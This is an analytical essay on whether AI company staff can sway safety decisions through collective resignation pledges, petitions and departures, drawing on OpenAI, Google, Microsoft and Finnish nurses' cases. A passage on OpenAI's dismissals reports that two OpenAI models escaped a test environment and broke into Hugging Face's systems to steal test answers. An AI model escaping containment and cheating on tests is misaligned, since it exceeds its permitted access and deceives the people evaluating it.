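The employees most willing to sign a threat to leave over safety may also be the ones a company can most easily spare. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that "we could leave" works as a threat only if leaving creates a problem the laboratory cannot solve another way. A team of safety researchers might resign over a rushed launch without delaying it. The engineers who train and run the model could delay the launch, but they may not share the objection.

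### Agreeing in advance to resign

A 2026 proposal on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, is meant to solve these problems before a crisis begins. Its opening example is a researcher who joins a company because of its safety promises and privately resolves to quit if the company breaks them. When the company does, the researcher is acting alone, so threatening to quit changes nothing, and threatening to quit next time is even less convincing.

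Under the proposal, employees would sign the same agreement to resign if the company crossed certain red lines. A third party would check who they were, keep their names confidential and report only how many had signed. It could also judge whether the company had crossed a line. The company would know in advance how many employees it would probably lose by crossing one. A company that advertised its caution would also look bad if none of its staff had signed.

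*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would have each signatory promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every leading laboratory made the same promise. Signatories could take leave or do only safety research. A website would publish a running total for each laboratory, identified by a code letter, and would reveal names only when every total reached N.

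The minimum number means that nobody has to go first. For the 400 employees, with their original thresholds and no job offer, a minimum of 200 would mean that nobody has to act, and nobody is named, unless 200 sign. The 360 employees willing to act alongside 200 colleagues could then sign at once, without waiting for 20 braver people to start. If the organisers set the minimum at 380, too few would sign for the agreement to take effect. The LessWrong version has no minimum, so a signatory might have to resign with only a handful of others. Adding a minimum would be an easy improvement.

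Keeping pledges secret is harder. The May proposal concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to confirm that a pledge comes from a real employee, since checking a work email address could alert the employer. Also, if N people must sign at every laboratory, the least willing workforce can block the rest. The proposed list of laboratories includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose researchers might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal.

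### The Finnish nurses

Finnish nurses nearly carried out a similar plan in 2007. Their union, Tehy, wanted a 24% pay rise over two years. This averaged €500 a month, according to The Irish Times' *Finnish nurses threaten all-out strike*, and the local authorities offered €30. In October Tehy gave notice that more than 12,000 health workers would resign on 20 November unless the two sides reached a deal. It had collected the signatures itself, from more parts of the health service than it first planned to call out, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life.

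The nurses could find work abroad. A union representative quoted in a news report archived by News Sniffer said thousands had moved to Sweden and Norway since the 1990s for better pay. Experts cited in the same report doubted that the signatures counted as legal resignations, and the union admitted this was a grey area.

The employers tried to break up the group. *Our last best hope in nurses pay* (2007) quotes press reports that they sent confirmation letters to the people on the union's lists and declared their posts vacant. The union called this an unlawful attempt to undermine its action. Lawful or not, such letters remind each nurse that she could lose her own job.

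*Precautions taken in view of the looming industrial action in health care* (2007), from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, describes the government's response, a bill that would let state offices order health workers to work if a staff shortage seriously endangered patients. Parliament passed it days before the deadline. According to EPSU, the European federation of public service unions, the employers and the union still agreed a pay deal late on 18 November. The union approved it the next day, and the mass resignation never took effect.

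The case shows that thousands of people can sign up weeks ahead, hold together under pressure and get a settlement, though it is unclear how many would have left without one. The nurses' campaign was also easier to organise than a safety pledge at an AI company would be, because they all wanted more money, they had a fixed date, and anyone could see whether a pay deal existed.

### Where a resignation agreement could fail

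A company's best response would be to keep to the letter of the red lines while continuing much as before, as the LessWrong proposal itself predicts. Google's Pentagon contract shows how this might look. Turner quotes it as stating that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

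Had Google's staff agreed to resign if the company permitted such uses, managers could have pointed to the first clause and critics to the second. Some signatories would have sincerely believed that Google had kept its word, and others would have welcomed a reason to believe it.

More precise wording helps only up to a point. Turner's proposal for limits and oversight ran to 25 pages, and few people would risk their job on someone else's reading of a document that long. Turner also quotes Demis Hassabis, who argues that principles fixed years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. A neutral judge could apply a shorter, looser text to cases nobody foresaw, but then employees would be promising to resign on someone else's judgement.

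Staff may also learn of a breach only after it has happened. Senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not sign. He learned from a Signal group that it had, and he writes that Google never announced the deal internally. By then resignations could punish Google but not prevent the signing. The threat of punishment might still deter a company, but only if it expects the breach to become known. An outside judge with no access to classified contracts or unreleased models would have to rely on leaks.

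Signatories might not leave when the time comes. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and more than 5,000 others pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that those at Google should now explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, withdraw from the pledge, or quit. He resigned over the deal himself and knows of only one other person who did.

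The comparison is a little unfair to the people who stayed, because the pledge did not mention resigning and they may not think the deal breaks it. An explicit promise to resign would be harder to explain away. But when the time came, each signatory would still check who else was leaving, and seeing others stay could persuade more people to stay. Neither proposal includes a penalty for staying, and the May proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed.

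Confidentiality protects people when they sign, but it makes their threat less convincing because the board can't tell whether 200 signatories include the company's best engineers or are mostly its newest recruits. The third party could help by publishing totals by team or seniority, though totals for a small team might reveal who had signed.

Employees on work visas take the greatest risk. In the United States, holders of the H-1B visa for skilled workers generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. The May proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States received their education elsewhere, although some of them are now citizens or permanent residents. For those who are neither, C includes their home and perhaps their family's right to stay, so they may sensibly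 refuse to sign even if they care as much as their colleagues do.

The LessWrong proposal suggests that non-profits could sponsor departing employees who need visas, since some non-profits are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas. The jobs would have to be real, and the proposal describes finding work for dozens of people, not hundreds. A rival AI company could sponsor far more. That would have suited OpenAI's staff in 2023, who wanted to keep working under Altman, but researchers who had resigned to slow AI down would still be building it if they joined a rival.

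## What a new employer must supply, and what the old company keeps

AI researchers who resign together take their skills but leave almost everything else behind. How soon they can resume work depends on what their next employer has. A cloud company with spare computers and rights to the same technology could put them to work almost at once. A new company with the same people and a billion dollars would have to buy or rebuild most of what they had lost.

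| What the work needs | What happens when staff leave | How a new employer could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and know-how | Goes with the staff, though the old company may sue over trade secrets | By hiring them |
| Computing capacity | Stays, and so do the bills for it | Its own data centres, or renting |
| Model weights | Stay | A licence, or a model of its own |
| Code and training data | Stay | A licence, or rebuilding them |
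| Freedom from lawsuits | Uncertain | A waiver from the old company |
| Unvested shares | Staff usually forfeit them | Cash or new shares |
| Customers | Their contracts stay, but they may switch later | Its own products and sales force |

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. A team without the old weights has to train a new model. Training should go faster the second time, because the team remembers which methods failed, but the team still needs the computers.

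### Why control of assets brings power

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore explained how owning an asset gives power over people in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). The owner can decide who uses the asset and shut out anyone who leaves. People who need the asset to be productive therefore have a reason to do what its owner wants.

Suppose Larkfield and its eighty engineers together earn $100 million a year. If the engineers left, Larkfield could earn $30 million by hiring replacements, and the engineers could earn $20 million at a start-up without Larkfield's model and computers. The two sides therefore earn $50 million more together than apart. If they split that gain equally, the engineers get $45 million and Larkfield gets $55 million.

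If the staff and the company earn *T* together, the staff could earn *a* elsewhere, and the company could earn *b* without them, then the staff's share is ½(*T* + *a* − *b*). Each extra dollar the staff could earn elsewhere raises their share by 50 cents.

Now suppose a rival has spare computers and a licence to Larkfield's model, so the engineers could earn $70 million there. Their share rises to $70 million, and Larkfield keeps the $30 million it could have earned without them.

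The same numbers show when a threat to leave over policy is believable. Engineers who earn $45 million at Larkfield would lose $25 million a year by leaving for the start-up, and few people would give up that much to stop six months of safety tests. They would earn $25 million more at the rival, so Larkfield's board would have good reason to believe a threat to go there.

Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that access to an important asset can bring power even without ownership, because people who work with it can acquire specialised skills and then threaten to withdraw them. An AI company owns its model, but it must let engineers work on the model for years, and they learn things that nobody else knows. As they do, b falls. The company's property ties the engineers to the company but also becomes less useful without them.

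### Microsoft's position in 2023

When Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, it already had most of what they would need. The fullest public account of Microsoft's rights is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), whose officials read internal documents from both companies.

Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's computing for both research and products, and had agreed to build a series of supercomputers that OpenAI had to buy. It also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept identical rights. Microsoft could independently sell products based on that technology, with some restrictions. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft's contracts also covered OpenAI's "know-how" and allowed it to place 20 full-time Microsoft employees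 inside OpenAI.

Customers would have had little reason to worry, since Microsoft already sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. During the crisis Nadella told an interviewer, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft confident of its AI setup, CEO says, not reliant on OpenAI*. At the 2026 trial he said he had been trying to reassure customers, The American Bazaar reported.

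He was probably exaggerating about the people. According to GeekWire, he also testified that by investing in OpenAI, Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams did not get one. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff were an unusually good match because Microsoft needed the staff and they needed what Microsoft controlled.

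The exclusive licence probably also narrowed the board's options. A company lending researchers to OpenAI would presumably have wanted rights to OpenAI's technology in return, and an exclusive licence ordinarily prevents the owner from granting them to anyone else.

Microsoft's licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), over which OpenAI retained exclusive rights. That exclusion might have mattered later, but in 2023 it did not stop Microsoft from using existing models. Microsoft had also once accepted a ban on pursuing AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. If the ban applied in November 2023, OpenAI could have challenged the new laboratory in court, but a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the few days the directors had.

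The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events that month. It found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that his executives and staff also played important parts. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors during the crisis, so its influence came mainly from what it could offer OpenAI's employees.

### What later agreements changed

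OpenAI has since become much less dependent on Microsoft for computing. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right too when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, although OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. By April 2026 OpenAI also had agreements with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

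Microsoft's rights to the technology have lasted better. The October agreement extended them to 2032 and, for the first time, included models developed after OpenAI reaches AGI. Rights to confidential research methods expire sooner, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms AGI, whichever comes first. But PPC Land notes that the definition of research methods leaves out model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone.

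In April 2026 Microsoft announced that its licence to OpenAI's technology would become non-exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its access to the technology, but OpenAI can now offer it to other partners too, which would give OpenAI more options if it lost its staff.

A team that left OpenAI for Microsoft today could therefore still work with OpenAI's models. Microsoft might want the team less than it did in 2023, because it has launched three AI models of its own, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*. But OpenAI now rents computers from more suppliers, so more companies with large data centres know its business well. Amazon and Google could offer its staff somewhere to work, although renting computers to OpenAI gives them no right to use its weights.

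### Teams hired under a licence

In March 2024, four months after the OpenAI crisis, Microsoft hired almost all of the staff of Inflection, an AI company with about 70 employees and a chatbot called Pi. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, moved with them to a new Microsoft division.

Microsoft paid about $650 million, of which around $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. That is about $9 million per employee, but most of it went to the company and its investors. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that investors received $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had invested.

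Microsoft told the regulator that it wanted a licence so its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of litigation. It said it already had a chatbot and did not need another. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) found that Microsoft had also acquired a team with shared projects and ways of working that could "immediately transition to the development of Microsoft's products". With access to Inflection's computing clusters as well, Microsoft had almost everything listed in the table.

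Inflection survived, but it appointed a new chief executive and switched its focus from consumers to business customers. At first it relied on some of its former employees, whom Microsoft lent back to it. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its chips.

Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, the maker of a popular coding assistant. OpenAI had agreed in May to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but the sale fell through. Google then paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of researchers. Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* puts that group at roughly 40, which would make the price nearly $60 million per person hired.

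About 200 of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed behind, and those who had joined in the previous year reportedly received nothing from Google's deal, according to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. Three days later Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought the product, the remaining technology and the rest of the business. It gave every employee a share of the proceeds and sped up their vesting. Evidently, the product could continue without the people Google most wanted.

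These cases support the premise that a team can soon become productive elsewhere, at least when its old company cooperates. Inflection and Windsurf both granted licences, and Inflection also promised not to sue. In each case the chief executive led the departure, and there is no public sign that he or his colleagues first threatened to leave unless the company changed. Nobody knows how well Microsoft or Google could have used the same people if a hostile board had refused to sign such agreements.

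Microsoft pointed out that, in the Inflection deal, each employee received an individual offer and no minimum number had to accept. Some stayed at Inflection and others went elsewhere. An employer that offers jobs to a whole company, as Microsoft did in 2023, may not know how much of the team it will get.

### Recruits and founders

Companies more often hire each other's researchers individually. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as suffering "talent raids" by rivals such as Meta. Meta develops its own models, so its recruits could start work without OpenAI's weights, but they had to join Meta's projects rather than continue their old ones. The departures may have harmed OpenAI, but it kept operating, and investors valued it at $852 billion by the time of the 2026 trial.

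Recruitment of this kind is ordinary turnover. It can hurt a company, but the employees who leave make no demands, and the employer can respond by offering more money. Salesforce's offers during the OpenAI crisis fall somewhere between individual recruitment and Microsoft's offer to everyone. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). His promise helped staff who wanted to leave, but Salesforce could not offer them OpenAI's technology because Microsoft had exclusive rights.

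Founders who leave to start a rival have to wait longer. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and started Anthropic. Less than three years later, Anthropic was strong enough that OpenAI's directors considered merging with it and making Dario Amodei chief executive. But the possibility that its staff might have an equally good company in three years would not make a board give way to a revolt this week. There is no public record of the Amodeis threatening to leave unless OpenAI met a demand, and their departure mattered because it gave OpenAI a serious competitor.

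By 2026 investors were offering such founders large sums. Four senior Google researchers, including Sanjay Ghemawat, formed Discovery Loop in August to speed up scientific research with AI, according to *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* (Kumar, 2026). Jeff Dean, whom Turner had hoped would threaten to leave Google over its Pentagon contract, is a co-founder. In December the company raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported. It had hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, so it had raised about $28 million per hire.

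Smaller teams have drawn interest from investors too. Former Google DeepMind researchers were seeking up to $700 million for a start-up called Emulate (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Miles Wang left OpenAI and was discussing a $200 million investment, at a valuation of $2 billion, in a drug-discovery company with no name or product (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5 billion, gave six new hires, some of them from Google DeepMind, the title of "cofounder" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

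With this much money available, a respected researcher no longer needs a large company's job offer to leave. But $1.2 billion is less than a tenth of what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI by 2023, and most of these founders chose new subjects, such as drugs or scientific discovery, rather than rebuilding their old employer's main product. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If it succeeds, a departing team would need far less from its next employer.

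None of these founders is publicly known to have offered to stay in return for a change of policy. There is therefore much better evidence that staff can leave and work elsewhere than that boards give way when staff threaten to leave. OpenAI in 2023 is the clearest case of staff using the prospect of ready jobs elsewhere to back a demand.

### What a company can withhold

A company cannot keep its staff's skills, but it can avoid equipping a likely destination in advance. OpenAI's experience suggests three precautions.

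The old company could keep its weights and code to itself. Partners can sell access to a model that runs on computers the company controls, without the right to modify the model or build on it. If a partner insists on broader rights, the contract could suspend them when the partner hires a large share of the company's staff within a few months. Competition law might limit such a clause, but the partner would know before making any job offers that it could lose those rights.

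OpenAI could also divide its computing among several suppliers. The CMA found that control of OpenAI's computing gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure" on the company. With several suppliers, OpenAI could keep working if one of them restricted capacity to help a revolt. That supplier could still hire the staff, though, and might already have a large data centre for them to use.

The old company could refuse to sell a licence or a waiver to whoever hires a departing team. The new employer would then have to risk lawsuits or keep the team away from work that resembled its old projects. Either would make the team less useful for a while.

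A board that waits until the team has left may find it hard to refuse the new employer's terms. Inflection's investors could recover their money because the company accepted Microsoft's terms. If it had refused, it would have kept its technology but lost most of the people who could improve it. The CMA thought AI technology was unlikely to stay competitive for long without an expert team to develop it. Directors in that position own technology that loses value every month, and the most eager buyer is probably the company that hired their staff.

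To refuse credibly, the company therefore needs a rule made in advance, for instance a charter provision that forbids such a licence unless the mission guardians agree. Staff would then know before threatening to leave that their next employer could not simply buy their old work. But the rule would also prevent a rescue like Inflection's if the company were failing for ordinary commercial reasons.

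### What it costs to withhold

OpenAI might never have become so valuable without the rights it gave Microsoft. Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's decision to invest, Piedmont Exedra reported. In return, OpenAI got $13 billion, custom-built supercomputers and, early on, cheaper computing, according to Quartz (2026). A young laboratory that refused such terms might have kept full control of its model, but the model might have been too weak for anyone to want.

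An established company has more choice of investors, but it cannot always undo its earlier bargains. OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf failed partly because its rights agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

Computing can also become a burden when staff leave. Anthropic's $417 billion of future leases would give its remaining employees plenty of machines, but the company would still owe the money. If too few people remained to earn it, the board would have a reason to concede. In the Larkfield example, the cost of unused computers would reduce what the company could earn without the engineers, and so increase their share.

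Secrecy inside the company has a similar drawback. If each engineer knew only one part of the system, a small group could not easily rebuild it elsewhere. But engineers would also find it harder to spot one another's mistakes, and the company would depend even more on the few people who understood the whole system. Rajan and Zingales's theory suggests that secrecy would shift power to those people without removing it.

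All these precautions work best when the new employer lacks a good model of its own. Google DeepMind or Meta could hire a rival's engineers and put them to work on its own systems without any licence. The engineers would lose some time learning an unfamiliar system and could not bring the old code, but they would not have to start from scratch.

Withholding the weights helps a board more when it has decided to hold something back. Larkfield's engineers could still try to rebuild a dangerous model for the rival, but without a licence to the original that would take time, and the delay may be worth having even if Larkfield never recovers. A rival with a licence like Microsoft's would not face that delay.

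If only OpenAI had held rights to its technology in November 2023, departing staff would have had to train new models or work on another company's. Toner might then have judged that the delay served the mission better than Altman's return. Sutskever would probably have signed the letter anyway, because he wanted to save the company itself.

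## Petitions, refusals and resignations: what they changed

Most employees who protest at AI companies sign petitions, decline work, talk to the press or resign one at a time, and never threaten to leave together. Such protests can hurt a company's reputation and recruiting but seldom stop its work, so managers can weigh that harm against what the company would lose by giving in. At Google, that potential loss grew sharply between 2018 and 2026. Staff protested against military contracts in both years but got much of what they wanted only in 2018.

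### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video. The work stayed secret until journalists revealed it in March 2018, according to The Intercept (2019).

Employees then petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). About 4,000 people signed (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). That was roughly one in twenty employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen resigned.

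Google partly gave way. On 1 June executives told staff that work on the contract would continue until it ended in March 2019, but that they would not renew it. They did not rule out other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). Days later the company published a set of AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In a statement to customers that day, Google said its cloud business "honors its contracts" and would keep working with the military on matters such as cybersecurity. The staff did not get Maven cancelled, but they won an end date and a written policy that covered much of their second demand.

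Ending Maven cost Google little. The contract was worth $9 million, although leaked messages showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence work. Even $250 million was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue in 2018. The principles may have cost Google much more, because in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner credits them with the company's decision that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

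After Google withdrew from Maven, another technology company took over the work, and Google let that company run some of it on ordinary Google cloud computers. The staff had redirected Google, but the military still got its software because it had other suppliers.

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making them, and announced the change in a post co-written by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the company still had to judge that a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Turner objects that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later. The 2018 petitioners had no say over changes to the policy they had won, so keeping it would have taken another campaign.

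### The Pentagon contract of 2026

By spring 2026 Google had won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract and supplied Gemini, its main AI model, to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. It was also negotiating to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

On 27 April, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject a classified military AI contract (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total later reached about a thousand (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). That was well under 1% of Alphabet's workforce, which had more than doubled since 2018.

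News that Google had signed the contract came out within a day of the letter. Managers told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the military. The contract requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted by Nolan, thought the terms gave the government more freedom than OpenAI's did.

Refusing had become much riskier than in 2018. When Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted, so Google could argue that its refusal would change little.

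Google's staff were also harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened employees' position across the industry. The DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know about the letter. A company can stall a petition by making it hard for employees to see who has signed, before it has enough signatures to attract more.

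The two explanations are difficult to separate, but the greater risk to Google's business would probably have been enough by itself. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract to calm 4,000 people. In 2026 it would have risked all its business with the government and government contractors, and 4,000 signatures might not have persuaded it to do that.

OpenAI's staff seem to have won slightly more than Google's. After OpenAI accepted its own Pentagon contract, some employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. We can't credit the staff alone, because the boycott also put pressure on the company, and Google's employees had no comparable help from customers.

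The Maven protest also made some Pentagon officials wary of Google years later, which its organisers could hardly have planned. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a New York Times report that in March 2026, before Google signed, these officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a contract under staff pressure in 2018. Their doubts grew when Jeff Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Giving in to staff once can therefore make a company look like an unreliable supplier for years. That risk might discourage managers from taking contracts their staff dislike, but it also gives them a reason to resist staff in the next dispute, to reassure customers.

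### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime gag

Few people left over the contract. They included Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android. In October two more researchers resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

One of them was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on moving electricity through power grids more efficiently. She first objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. As Breese describes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026), Liguori wrote to her team about Nimbus in August 2025 and asked to discuss it at a meeting. A senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and she says the company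 deleted any that contained the word "genocide".

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became public, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned on 20 October. Her absence could not hinder the contract, because her project was unrelated to it.

She had more effect by speaking publicly. In doing so she broke a lifetime non-disparagement clause in her employment contract, which barred her from ever criticising Google. Colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about them.

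In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. Google also said that new employees would face no such restrictions after they left, but it left the clause in existing contracts, IBTimes UK reported.

The evidence that staff caused this change is fairly good, because the executive was answering the specific complaint they had just raised. Google also gave up little by making it. Wilkins notes doubts about whether the company could lawfully have enforced the clause, and one employee thought its purpose was simply "to basically intimidate people". In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), Liguori said that even one person breaking the rules from inside "makes the difference". She helped change the clause, but Google kept both Nimbus and the Pentagon contract.

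The concession could still help later protesters, because someone who resigns from Google can now explain why with less fear of a lawsuit. Protesting while employed remains risky. In May 2026 the legal campaign group Foxglove announced, in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, a court case by an engineer who says Google dismissed them for objecting to its work for Israel. By then, DeepMind staff in Britain had also asked Google to recognise a union.

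### Pacing the Frontier

"Pacing the Frontier", a large open letter from employees in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development, which the letter said the world lacked. It made no demand of their employers. The employees were especially worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them.

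About a thousand people had signed the AI company employees' petition for US government regulation on the day it appeared, and more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). According to a later letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 of the signers were OpenAI employees. That is nearly a third of the total, but about half as many as signed OpenAI's letter in 2023, when the company was far smaller.

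Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause yet. Staff and executives were asking a third party for the same thing, so the letter is weak evidence that employees can overrule managers.

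The letter may also have helped employees by showing researchers at each company how many people at rival companies shared their concern. But it is unclear how many of the 1,200 would have signed without their executives' approval, and employees would depend on those people in a real conflict with managers.

Four months later, Anthropic did slow down slightly. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Staff had expressed concern before then, most visibly when Jacob Coxon resigned in September.

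That sequence does not show that staff pressure caused the delay. There is no known petition for a delay, and no employee is known to have threatened to leave without one. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he had signed the July letter himself, so he may have wanted to slow down anyway. Employees might have persuaded him in private, but showing that would require internal messages like those that came out in the Musk lawsuit, or an account from someone who took part in the decision.

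### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that summer in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to steal the answers to their test. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter adopted.

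OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to METR, the outside research group auditing the incident.

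The three researchers gave a different account in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts online:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR. He says that OpenAI told him, orally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with the group. The researchers write that the company was still developing its rules for such an investigation, and that he did his best to follow them.
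- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable", which means that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

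All three deny leaking a story to the press about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor.

Both sides agree that Wang opened an executive's email and that Korbak and Balesni discussed their work with outsiders. They disagree about whether OpenAI's rules and managers allowed it. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and the researchers are defending their reputations, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

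Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, including about signing petitions. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people at the company were now afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a permanent place in the company, to avoid making its models any harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outsiders. Their letter ended with the slogan of the 2023 revolt, that OpenAI "is nothing without its people". No one is known to have threatened to leave over these dismissals, and OpenAI publicly defended its decision the day after the letter appeared.

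### Whether to leave

By autumn 2026 several safety researchers had concluded that they should not work for the leading companies. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned from Google DeepMind in September. Chughtai warned that AI might be advancing faster than alignment research, and Engels warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years (Kanchwala 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged others to do the same in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

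Employees may leave because their good work can make the rest of the company look better than it is. Liguori came to see her energy research as "the nice face of the devil", because Google could advertise it while selling AI to armed forces. A safety team might similarly improve the image of a company that ignores its advice.

Dean and Hassabis stayed at Google despite their 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Turner thinks governments and employers learn from this that safety-minded people will not act even when a company does what they have most clearly opposed, and so will take such people's next promise less seriously.

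Hassabis has made the best-known case for staying. After failing to win DeepMind a more independent legal structure within Google, he decided to build trust with its leaders instead. People who do that are "at the table", he said, and can help decide safety questions when they arise. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis anyway.

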